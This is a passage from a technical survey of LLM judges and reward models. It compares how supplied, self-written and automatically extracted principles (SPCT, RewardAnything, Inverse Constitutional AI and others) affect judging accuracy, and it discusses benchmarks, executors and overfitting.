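The DeepSeek judge writes its own principles, as the name Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) indicates. On their project page, Zhou and colleagues make it sound as if the judge selects them from a list, because they contrast their result with "the findings of SPCT" and describe the alternative to their own method as selecting principles from a reference set.

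The prompt templates explain the confusion. DeepSeek-GRM's default prompt lists four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. For each, it describes what earns 9–10, 6–8, 3–5 or 1–2 points. The judge must also state other criteria specific to the query, with weights. Liu and colleagues describe the general criteria as examples and basic guidance. The judge uses them at least sometimes. In two of the three Tribonacci judgments, it scores the programs under the four supplied headings before giving an overall score.

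DeepSeek-GRM therefore works from a supplied list of general principles and adds its own. When the paper compares "self-generated" principles with others, that list may well be present in both conditions.

Zhou and colleagues use a prompt worded much like the DeepSeek template, but without its four criteria. The word "other", which earlier looked like a trace of the list in their training comparison, could be left over from that template. They introduce the comparison by noting that SPCT provides principles in the user prompt, so the list they supplied may have been DeepSeek's four criteria rather than Align-Anything's principle.

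Set side by side, the results conflict very little:

| Comparison | Liu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge receives outside principles at test time | More accurate | More accurate |
| Judge trained by reinforcement learning receives them at test time | Slightly less accurate | Less accurate |
| Training with a general list against training without one | No comparison | Less accurate on unfamiliar sets with the list |

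DeepSeek put a list of four general criteria in its prompt, but Zhou's team found that a list in the prompt made their judge generalise worse. DeepSeek's paper has no comparable result, because none of its ablations removes the four criteria. Its experiment without principle generation removes only the specific principles that the model writes.

The list might also be less harmful in DeepSeek's setting. Its judge is almost four times as large, works with text only, and was trained on several preference datasets covering tasks such as mathematics and general instructions. A judge trained on such different tasks can't do well by just repeating the four criteria. Zhou's judge was trained on 30,000 pairs from one dataset, where applying the list rigidly may have been good enough. Retraining DeepSeek-GRM without the four criteria would test this.

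### Whether the stated criteria cause the verdict

These experiments all measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to how much a judge depends on its principles. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard rose by 1.9 points when filtered principles replaced its own. On 1,000 pairs, that gain could come from 19 corrected verdicts and no other changes, or from 69 corrected verdicts and 50 new errors. The principles have far more influence in the second case. It would help to report how many verdicts change under new principles, alongside how many change when the judge is rerun with the old ones.

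A judge's verdict does not always follow from the criteria it writes, as a failure case in Liu and colleagues' paper shows. A user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer are wrong. Response 1 admits that it has no access to live prices and explains how to find them, while response 2 offers a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM writes six criteria and finds that response 2 does well on price accuracy (30%) and updating the table (15%), response 1 does well on guidance (20%) and clarity (15%), and both meet the last two. By those weights, response 2 leads 65 to 55. DeepSeek-GRM nevertheless gives response 1 a score of 7 and response 2 a score of 5, while the label favours response 2.

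Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the judge's inability to check live prices. But the judge would have matched the label if its verdict had followed its own analysis. Many readers would agree with the judge, since response 1 is honest about what the model can't know. Honesty may have decided the verdict, but it wasn't one of the six criteria.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tries to measure such mismatches by having a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether each criticism supports the verdict. This check could catch the cryptocurrency case, but not a judge that picks a winner first and then writes a criticism to match, because the criticism would be consistent with the verdict.

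*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) evaluates the quality of the judge's reason instead. An evaluator that knows the correct answer checks whether the judge named a specific, substantive difference between the responses. Praise for formatting or conciseness doesn't count, nor does an unsupported claim that one answer is more accurate. By this standard, o3-mini's praise for an advertisement's emoji would fail, and o3's remark about the missing product name would pass. The check covers only correct verdicts, so it misses judgments like the cryptocurrency one, where the analysis favoured the labelled answer but the scores did not. Even when the reason is good, the judge may have added it after choosing the verdict.

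Finding out what causes a verdict requires an intervention. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested judges that compare two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels attached to them. They showed the judge no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, an official-looking badge that carried no information, or swapped labels followed by the true ones.

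A judge that relies on the summaries should give the same verdicts and explanations regardless of the labels and badges. Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially affected both. They also compared explanations in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, since a judge can keep its verdict and still change its reasons to suit a label.

Tapwal and colleagues' study is directly relevant to supplied principles because one version of the judge had to reason through four given criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They warn that such a list can give a judge more material for rationalising a choice. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary under each criterion, with quotations from the source. It can't edit these notes and must base its scores on them alone. The weighted scores then determine the ranking. This made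 verdicts and explanations markedly more stable than the other methods did.

The remedy would have prevented the cryptocurrency verdict, where the scores departed from the analysis. It is less certain to keep bias out of the notes, because the judge reads both summaries before writing them. A stable verdict under changing labels also doesn't show that the judge's stated reasons are its real ones, since a judge that always chose the longer summary and praised its accuracy would pass the label test every time.

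A more demanding test would change the principle so that the correct verdict reverses. The judge would see the same pair twice, once with "prefer the answer that gives more information" and once with "prefer the shortest answer that meets the request". For the ocean pair, a judge that follows its principles should choose the three-species answer the first time and the two-species answer the second. Neither DeepSeek-GRM nor Zhou's judge was trained to do this, because their rewards came from fixed labels that gave each pair only one correct verdict.

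## Reward models trained to follow any stated principle

A judge has to use the principle in its prompt if the principle changes from one training example to the next and the correct verdict depends on it. Yu and colleagues, at Peking University and Tencent, built such a judge, RewardAnything, in June 2025. They reason that a judge trained on enough principles should be able to apply one it has never seen, just as a chatbot trained on enough instructions can follow new ones. Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, since they appear to have trained their judge with the same principles throughout.

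### Training RewardAnything

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand about the content, structure, tone, logic or style of a response. One favours illustrative examples, for instance, and another favours plain language without jargon. They kept 50 principles for a benchmark, RABench, and used the other 150 for training. They built both datasets in much the same way:

1. Several language models answer a prompt, each with an instruction to follow one chosen principle.
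2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each response from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the principle, and rank all the responses.
3. A program merges the four opinions. It searches each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of responses whose order enough of the judges support (three of the four, for example), and keeps the longest sequence it finds.

The training set has about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, and no human labels. In the merging step, the program puts every response outside the agreed sequence at the bottom, so a response that divides the judges can end up below one that they all consider poor.

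Training starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and uses GRPO. The model reads the principle, the prompt and all the responses, then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. It does this 20 times per example. Accuracy makes up 85% of the reward and correct formatting the other 15%.

This reward depends on how serious an error is, unlike the two-valued verdict reward in earlier sections. If the reference scores for responses A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, the reward penalizes putting B above A more than putting C above B. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the reference. When Yu and colleagues gave credit only for exact matches, accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 78.2%.

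### One set of responses under two principles

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The principle calls for gentle teasing and playful humour. RewardAnything scores four responses:

- a serious refusal with a list of legal ways to get a console gets 1;
- a joke about distractions and disguises, followed by a reminder that stealing is a bad idea, gets 5;
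- a cheerful introduction followed by a list of tools for opening the console gets 2;
- a playful refusal that suggests earning the money gets 4.

If the principle were instead "decline clearly and suggest legal alternatives", the serious refusal should move from the lowest score to the highest, and the joke about disguises should score lower. A judge trained on fixed preference labels could give only one of these rankings.

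RewardAnything's ranking in this example also contradicts its scores. It ranks the serious refusal third and the list of tools last, although the list has the higher score. Part of the format reward was meant to prevent this.

### Results on RABench

RABench takes its prompts, but not its responses or labels, from RewardBench. Two people checked each merged ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those both considered valid. The checkers agreed with each other 89% of the time. The final benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The checkers approved or rejected finished rankings instead of making their own, so they may have approved some orders they wouldn't have chosen.

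| Judge | Type | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained on 150 principles | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General language model | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General language model | 72.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Score-only | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardAnything before training | 71.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score-only | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Score-only | 63.0% |

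Training added 10.6 points on principles the model had never seen, which is strong evidence that the skill carries over to new principles. But the new principles are fairly similar to the old ones, because the same people wrote all 200 and the benchmark covers the same five categories. Holding out a whole category, such as tone, would be a harder test. Part of the gain could also come from learning how the four labelling models use the 1-to-5 scale. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the labels, so their own results are not independent of those labels.

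Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version without any principles, which reached 67.4%, 14.5 points less than the full model. A judge that doesn't know the principle can often still pick the right response on overall quality, because stronger language models probably follow the principle better and also write better answers in general. Every response in a set is also written to follow the same principle, which helps the judge guess what it is; if all of them are full of jokes, for example, the principle is probably about humour.

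Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave only 62.3%, well below the untrained model. Yu and colleagues think imitation led the model to memorise. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when the trained judge had to give its scores without reasoning.

### New rules and new data

The 14.5-point loss does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose judge did better on unfamiliar data without supplied principles, because the two experiments measure different kinds of generalisation. RABench tests whether a judge can apply a new rule. Its labels were made by applying that rule, so removing it takes away information that even a perfect judge would need. An out-of-distribution preference set contains new pairs whose labels follow an unstated rule, so the judge must infer what the annotators wanted.

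Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, express the distinction as a bound. Let Δ be how much better one response is than the other, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate of this. If c is the true criterion and ĉ is the one the judge guesses, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the true criterion. The second is the change in its estimate when it uses its guessed criterion instead. Suppose response A is really 3 points better than response B, and the judge would put A 2 points ahead under the true criterion but 1 point behind under its guess. The total error is 4 points, with 1 from applying the criterion badly and 3 from guessing the wrong one. Stating the criterion removes the second term, provided the judge follows it, so RABench measures mostly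 the first term, while a preference set with a hidden rule measures both.

A judge could pass either test and fail the other. In an invented example, food-safety inspectors compare pairs of cooking answers and always prefer the one less likely to make someone ill, but nobody writes this rule down. One judge has learned to apply any stated rule correctly 90% of the time. With no rule in its prompt, it picks the more detailed answer, which matches the inspectors' choice on 55% of pairs. Another judge ignores stated rules but notices undercooked chicken and unsafe storage, and it matches the inspectors on 80% of pairs.

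A test like the reversal test for the ocean pair would show both judges each pair twice, asking once for the shorter answer and once for the more detailed one. If the shorter answer is always the less detailed one, the rule-following judge would score 90%. The other judge makes the same choice under both rules, so it would score exactly 50%, however well it understood food safety. If an inspector wrote down the real criterion, though, the rule-following judge would also score 90% on the inspectors' pairs and outscore the other judge there.

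Pitis and colleagues used this design for a dataset of over 20,000 examples, in which every preference reverses under an alternative context. Judging overall quality doesn't help a model on this dataset, though it does on RABench. They found that existing models benefited from added context but sometimes failed to take full account of it. A 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to use context outperformed GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the datasets they tested.

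### Ordinary benchmarks with a principle added

Yu and colleagues also tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench, whose hard portion pairs correct, concise answers with incorrect ones that are longer and better formatted. They gave the model a principle that put factual correctness above length and presentation. The prompts were new, but the supplied principle matched the benchmark's definition of the right answer.

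Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% on RM-Bench, the best result in their comparison. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace this figure to an averaging error. RM-Bench weights its four domains equally, but Yu and colleagues weighted them by number of prompts, which gave mathematics extra weight. The corrected figure is 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of the largest version of RM-R1, a judge that writes its own criteria and has four times as many parameters. The same correction lowers the untrained Qwen3-8B from 75.0% to 71.3%, so training still added about 12 points.

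On the hard portion, RewardAnything scores 81.5% after the correction and RM-R1 scores 76.7%. On the easy portion, RM-R1 leads by 89.5% to 85.6%. This pattern fits the argument that a stated rule can keep a judge from relying on a shortcut such as length, and that the rule helps less where the shortcut leads to the right answer.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a competing judge called Flexible Principles. Each training example has a response, a principle and a "yes" or "no" answer for whether the response satisfies the principle. The 1,414 principles come from written human feedback, and most are a single word such as "clarity". The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). One version computes it without writing any reasoning, and another reasons first.

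They also varied the principles given to the version that doesn't reason:

| Principles in training | Principles at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Many | "Accuracy of information" for everything | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| "Helpfulness" only | One fixed principle | 79.9% | 71.4% |

Training on many principles raised the score on RM-Bench by 2 points and lowered it on JudgeBench by half a point when the judge used one fixed principle at test time. The idea that training on varied principles makes a better judge in general therefore has some support, but only from RM-Bench.

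The further gain from choosing a principle for each category warrants caution. For RM-Bench's safety prompts, Wang and colleagues used "safety compliance" where a model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" where it should answer, which practically reveals the right response to the judge. Safety prompts account for about two-thirds of the 1.7-point gain on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues used "ethical compliance" for reasoning problems, an odd description that they may have chosen because it scored well.

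### Following one criterion at a time

Wang and colleagues built their own test of principle-following, PrincipleBench, from 487 human-labeled response pairs. For each pair, three annotators had to agree that one response satisfied a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other didn't. The Flexible Principles judge that answers immediately scored 91.6%, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which never saw the principle, scored 89.5%. A response that repeats itself or contains errors is usually worse overall, so a judge rarely needs the principle to choose correctly.

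RewardAnything got only 73.5% on PrincipleBench, and *R3* (2025), a judge designed to accept any rubric, got 67.2%. *R3* uses training datasets about a tenth the size of those used for many of its competitors. Both models were at a disadvantage against the NVIDIA judges, because PrincipleBench comes from the same data collection as those judges' training sets. They also had to choose correctly in both presentation orders, while the NVIDIA judge scored each response separately. Presentation order affects RewardAnything's accuracy on JudgeBench, which was 77.1% when the preferred response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

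Response pairs make a better test when human judgements of them conflict across criteria. For *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had nine doctoral students compare answers to questions about images under one criterion at a time. In 315 of the 425 prompts, at least two criteria favour different responses. For instance, one answer might be more expressive while the other has fewer factual errors. Their strictest measure counts a prompt only if the judge is right under every criterion. On open-ended questions, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right under every criterion for 32.78% of prompts.

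Zhou and colleagues built their judges on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was tested on the same open-ended questions. It was right under all criteria for 9.41% of prompts, while guessing would get roughly 10%, given an average of 3.3 criteria per prompt. It resolved 17.28% of the conflicts between two criteria, below the 25% expected from independent guesses, because it often picked the same response under both. A judge built on this model may therefore have had trouble using supplied principles from the start.

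Training on overall preferences barely improved accuracy under individual criteria. Three judges built on the same model were right 55–56% of the time, compared with 54% before the training. One of them, UnifiedReward, resolved only 8.38% of the conflicts. Xiong and colleagues selected hard pairs, so these figures understate the models' performance on ordinary ones.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) extends the approach to other media, including video, audio and 3D objects. It contains 3,725 human-annotated comparisons, each made under a written criterion.

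Judges also have difficulty applying a long list of principles. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *EVALUESTEER*, using 165,888 synthetic comparisons. They gave six judges profiles of imaginary users, based on a worldwide survey of values, and asked which of two responses each user would prefer. A full profile held around 200 statements about values and four about style. The best judge was right 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% with the full profile. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the judge received only the relevant statements.

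The 99% is partly by design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly in this condition. Still, the gap shows that even when the right principle is somewhere in the prompt, the judge has to work out which statements apply, which is a smaller version of the inference problem.

Checking a single, specific requirement isn't always reliable either. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges on items such as whether a response cites at least three clues in each explanation, and reports considerable differences between judge models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that even frontier models made a substantial number of errors when judging research and coding tasks carried out by AI agents, and that weaker models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Checking several requirements at once was faster but less accurate.

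### Who writes the principle

The main objection to these judges is that someone still has to write the right principle. The filtered principles in Liu and colleagues' swap experiments don't solve this, because filtering them required the labels.

Yu and colleagues tested how much a principle's wording matters on the hard portion of RM-Bench. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when length was used only to break ties. It did notably worse when correctness and length were given equal importance. Asking for responses that are "accurate and detailed" sometimes gave worse results than the almost empty principle "Good responses are preferred". The best results in that comparison came from a principle that also included a rule for when the goals conflict, such as always preferring a correct, concise answer to an incorrect, detailed one.

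A general list like "instruction following, clarity and informativeness" names several goals without ranking them, like the lists that did badly. If Zhou and colleagues supplied such a list, ranking the goals might have improved their results, although their judge was not trained to follow varied rules.

People can read a written principle and change it without retraining the judge. Suppose a company's judge keeps favouring long answers. If the prompt asks for "accurate and detailed" responses, the likely cause is visible, and someone can rewrite the sentence and score the same responses again within minutes. If the judge learned the preference from labels, the company would have to discover the pattern, collect new labels and train again. Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful user profile from as few as 16 to 32 expressed preferences, so users don't always have to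 write the principle themselves.

This flexibility requires extra computation. *RubriX* (2026) points out that a judge with a rubric in its prompt has to process the whole text again for every judgment, so long rubrics with detailed descriptions of each score take a lot of compute.

A readable principle also doesn't guarantee that the judge follows it. Yu and colleagues leave open how sensitive RewardAnything is to small changes in phrasing, and whether someone could manipulate it through the wording of a principle.

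## Extracting written principles from preference datasets

A program, rather than a person, can write the principles in a judge's prompt. It infers them once from a dataset's labels, stores them as a short text, and puts that text in the prompt for every later pair. This method falls between inferred and supplied principles.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, principles produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the direction and treated the task as compression. Their method, ICAI, looks for the list c that maximises

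agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences that a language model M gives when it reads the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit n on the number of principles keeps the list readable, and it also rules out a useless solution with one entry for each pair. The algorithm has five steps:

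1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair with its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each principle into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the principles whose vectors lie close together.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one random principle from each cluster.
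4. **Test.** A language model goes through the pairs and records, for each principle, whether it favours the first response, favours the second, or doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that mislead more often than they help and, by default, those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

The last two steps matter most. Without them, accuracy fell on every dataset that Findeis and colleagues tried. The filter resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' swap experiment, but ICAI can filter on training pairs and then be applied to new ones.

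For their main test on human labels, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval's 648 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. They extracted lists of principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well with a list as without one, which isn't surprising, because its preferences already resemble the annotators'. So they reversed all the labels and repeated the test. GPT-4o now matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with one. With all 648 pairs, split evenly between extraction and testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

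A written list can therefore override a judge's habits, but it need not contain much detail to do so. In the smaller test, a judge that always contradicted its own first verdict would have matched 73% of the reversed labels, more than the judge matched using the extracted list.

How well the lists worked also depended on the model using them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels when given the same lists, which GPT-4o had written. Anthropic's Claude models did better but still lost some accuracy.

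In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues tested how well individual principles matched about 13,000 preferences from three datasets. "Emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58.0% of the preferences where it applied in PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics. It matched only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. A judge supplied with this principle from PRISM would therefore do worse than chance on those Chatbot Arena pairs.

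A principle that favours overly lengthy responses did better, scoring 57.1% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. So a principle can transfer between datasets and still be undesirable. Deleting it may make the list match fewer of the original labels, but that is not a reason to keep it.

### Recovering principles that were already known

High agreement with the labels doesn't show that a list contains the annotators' real criteria, for the reasons given earlier. Checking that requires data for which the criteria are known. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, made such a dataset from five principles in the Constitutional AI paper. They had GPT-4o rewrite 150 poor responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data, each according to one of the five principles, and treated the rewritten versions as the preferred responses. They used 100 pairs for extraction and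 50 for testing, with equal numbers for each principle.

They also tried to fix two weaknesses of ICAI. Its proposed principles were often too specific, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Its random choice within a cluster could also keep a bad proposal over a good one. In their first revision, they asked for more general principles and kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster. In the second, they grouped the preference pairs themselves by how the two responses differ, and had the model propose principles from three similar pairs at a time.

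To measure recovery, a language model matched the extracted principles with the true ones and scored their similarity from 1 to 10.

| List | Test labels reconstructed | Similarity to the true list |
|---|---|---|
| The true list itself | – | 5.8 |
| Original ICAI | 92% | 5.0 |
| First revision | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated list (cats over dogs, and so on) | 62.5% | 2.2 |

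The true list scored only 5.8 out of 10 when compared with itself, so the scale is unreliable. Henneking and Beger suggest reading the other scores relative to 5.8 instead of 10. On that reading, all three extracted lists came much closer to the true list than to the unrelated one.

But an average over five principles can hide a missing one. Suppose a list recovered four principles perfectly but had an irrelevant one in place of the fifth. Its average similarity would be (4 × 5.8 + 2.2) / 5, or about 5.1. If it got every pair right for those four principles and did as well as the unrelated list on the rest, it would reconstruct 92.5% of the labels. Original ICAI scored 5.0 and 92%. These scores are what we would expect if it had missed a principle, though they don't show that it did.

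The two measures also ranked the methods differently. The first revision reconstructed the most labels, but its list was no closer to the truth than the original's. With 50 test pairs, the difference between 92% and 94% is a single pair, so reconstruction could hardly distinguish the methods.

This dataset is also much easier than real preference data because each preferred response is a rewrite of the other, made to satisfy one principle. On 500 ordinary pairs from the same harmlessness data, the judge reconstructed 60.65% of the labels using the list extracted by original ICAI and 56.6% using the unrelated list, which includes preferences about cats. Most of the extracted list's small advantage over guessing could therefore have come from how the judge already assesses harm. An unrelated list is easy to add as a control, and studies of supplied principles would be easier to interpret if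 more of them included one.

Henneking and Beger got a larger improvement from richer labels. UltraFeedback records a rating for each response as well as which one won. Giving the model these ratings while it proposed principles, with no other change to the first revision, raised reconstruction from 73.8% to 76.8%.

### Coverage, accuracy and executors

ICAI's test step gives two numbers for each principle, which Clifford and colleagues define as follows:

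coverage = (pairs to which the principle applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs on which it favours the labelled winner) / (pairs to which it applies)

Say there are 400 pairs. "Gives concrete steps" applies to 200 of them and is right on 120, so its coverage is 50% and its accuracy 60%. "Keeps to the stated word limit" applies to 20 and is right on 18, for a coverage of 5% and an accuracy of 90%. Correct votes minus incorrect votes equals

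400 × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

which comes to 40 for the first principle and 16 for the second. ICAI would rank the first one higher, although the second is a much better guide wherever a prompt sets a word limit.

A principle can also have high accuracy by chance when it applies to very few pairs. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1 and selected the 30 principles that together gave the best result on the training pairs. The median principle applied to 0.4% of those pairs, or about two out of 520. The principles' average accuracy was 88.0% on the training pairs and 59.4% on the test pairs, which is ordinary overfitting. A principle such as "Includes more specific hashtags" may fit the labels of two training pairs perfectly but be irrelevant to the next two hundred pairs.

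Even a list of good principles doesn't produce a verdict until an executor combines them. For the ocean pair, imagine an extracted constitution with three entries:

- "respects limits stated in the request", 80% accurate in training, which favours A with its two species;
- "offers more information", 60% accurate, which favours B;
- "answers in a full sentence", 58% accurate, which also favours B.

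Under the same written principles, a majority vote picks B by two to one, but a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks A.

Probability theory gives a way to choose between a priority vote and a majority vote if the principles err independently and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. Each vote should then have a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the principle's accuracy. The first principle gets a weight of 1.39, and the other two get 0.41 and 0.32, so A wins by 1.39 to 0.73. If the accuracies were 65%, 62% and 62%, the weights would be 0.62, 0.49 and 0.49, and B would win. A priority vote therefore suits a list with one outstanding principle, while a majority vote suits a list of weak ones. Independence is doubtful here because longer answers tend to offer more information and to use full sentences, so the two votes for B partly count the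 same evidence twice.

Clifford and colleagues compared executors using each of six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They also tested ICAI+, a refined method that discards candidate principles early if they rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, ICAI+ shows the model examples where the principle worked and where it failed, and the model rewrites it. The refined principles often contain exceptions. For example, one favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

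| Executor | Test labels reconstructed, ICAI | Test labels reconstructed, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees) | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The judge's one-point gain is well within the 95% intervals of about ±2 points. The majority vote's 3.9-point gain is more convincing. With ICAI's principles, the judge and the majority vote gave the same verdict on 73.4% of the test pairs, and refinement raised this to 78.4%. After refinement, the choice of executor still changed the verdict on more than a fifth of the pairs, even though both executors were about equally accurate.

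The single decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that may explain why. A tree checks one principle at a time. For odd d, it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over d principles exactly, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority rule needs only 2d + 1, or 59. Trees small enough to read or to avoid overfitting therefore lean toward priority rules, which work poorly for lists of weak principles.

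Clifford and colleagues argue that a language model judging with a constitution decides which principles matter, fills in missing criteria and settles conflicts by its own preferences, so part of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution. The drop in accuracy from training to test pairs supports their argument. With ICAI's principles, the majority vote fell from 69.5% to 60.7%, while the judge fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. A judge that relied only on an overfitted list should have fallen further. Some of the difference arises because the program had chosen the principles to suit the majority vote on the training pairs. Their main comparison doesn't include a judge without a constitution, which would show how much the list contributed to the 64.5%.

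An accuracy of about 65% looks low next to the results of trained judges, but disagreement among annotators limits what any list can reach.

### Do two models read a principle the same way?

Before any executor combines the votes, a model has to decide what each principle implies for a given pair. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. With ICAI's principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought it did, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for this second figure. Its results section and tables give 72.2%, and 73.0% for the refined principles, so the list has probably picked up the wrong number.)

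Refinement barely helped, even though it made the principles more explicit. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, mostly because of the weakest model. An exception such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" removes one ambiguity but adds another condition to judge.

Part of the disagreement is noise. When the same model was run twice on the same principle and pair, it gave the same direction 80.5% of the time. Suppose each model has a settled reading of a principle for each pair and departs from it at random. An 80.5% rate means it departs from that reading on about 11% of votes. Two such models would agree 72.2% of the time if their settled readings differed on about 14% of votes. Under these rough assumptions, random variation accounts for more of the disagreement than different interpretations do, although Clifford and colleagues put more emphasis on the interpretations.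 Averaging several runs would reduce the noise but not the 14% difference in settled readings.

The text of supplied principles doesn't by itself determine the criteria a judge applies. If a developer extracts a list of principles with GPT-4o and gives it to a small open model, the small model may apply some of them in the opposite direction. Developers therefore have to test the list again when they change the judge.

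The models also proposed different principles. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced lists that reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels. The DeepSeek list includes understanding the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. The GPT-4o-mini list includes inviting further elaboration, practical advice on cash flow, and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of runs because the accuracies were so close, so it is an illustration and not a typical case. Still, a developer who had seen only one of the lists could not have told from its accuracy that a very different one fitted the labels about as well.

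### Starting from the responses instead of the reasons

ICAI begins with a language model's guess at why an annotator made a choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with the differences between the responses and leave the labels until last:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the program subtracts one vector of a pair from the other.
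2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

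The first three steps give what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair tend to differ. The fourth gives the expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label. If both responses are always equally formal, no method could find a preference about formality in the annotators' choices, even a strong one.

The principles that can be extracted from a dataset depend on how its responses differ. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. A list extracted from PRISM could hardly include a principle about sustainability, even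 if PRISM's annotators had strong views on the subject. A judge given that list for Community Alignment would have no principle covering one of the largest effects there, a win rate 34 points lower for responses that emphasised sustainability.

The preferences expressed in different datasets can also conflict. Reddit users preferred informal language and jokes, while annotators in PRISM and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data disliked them. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in the Anthropic data. A judge trained on a mixture of these datasets receives contradictory labels, and only differences between the prompts could indicate which rule applies. A separate list of principles for each dataset would at least make the conflict visible.

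Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well their features predict the labels. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over the datasets, while an ordinary reward model, fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, reached 0.766. By this measure, a readable description of about four differences per pair achieves roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

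Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response, so the extracted features could also be compared with their stated reasons, which the method never saw. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone that the extracted features relate to the annotators' reasons, though the high rate for random features suggests that many of the descriptions are general enough to fit almost any explanation.

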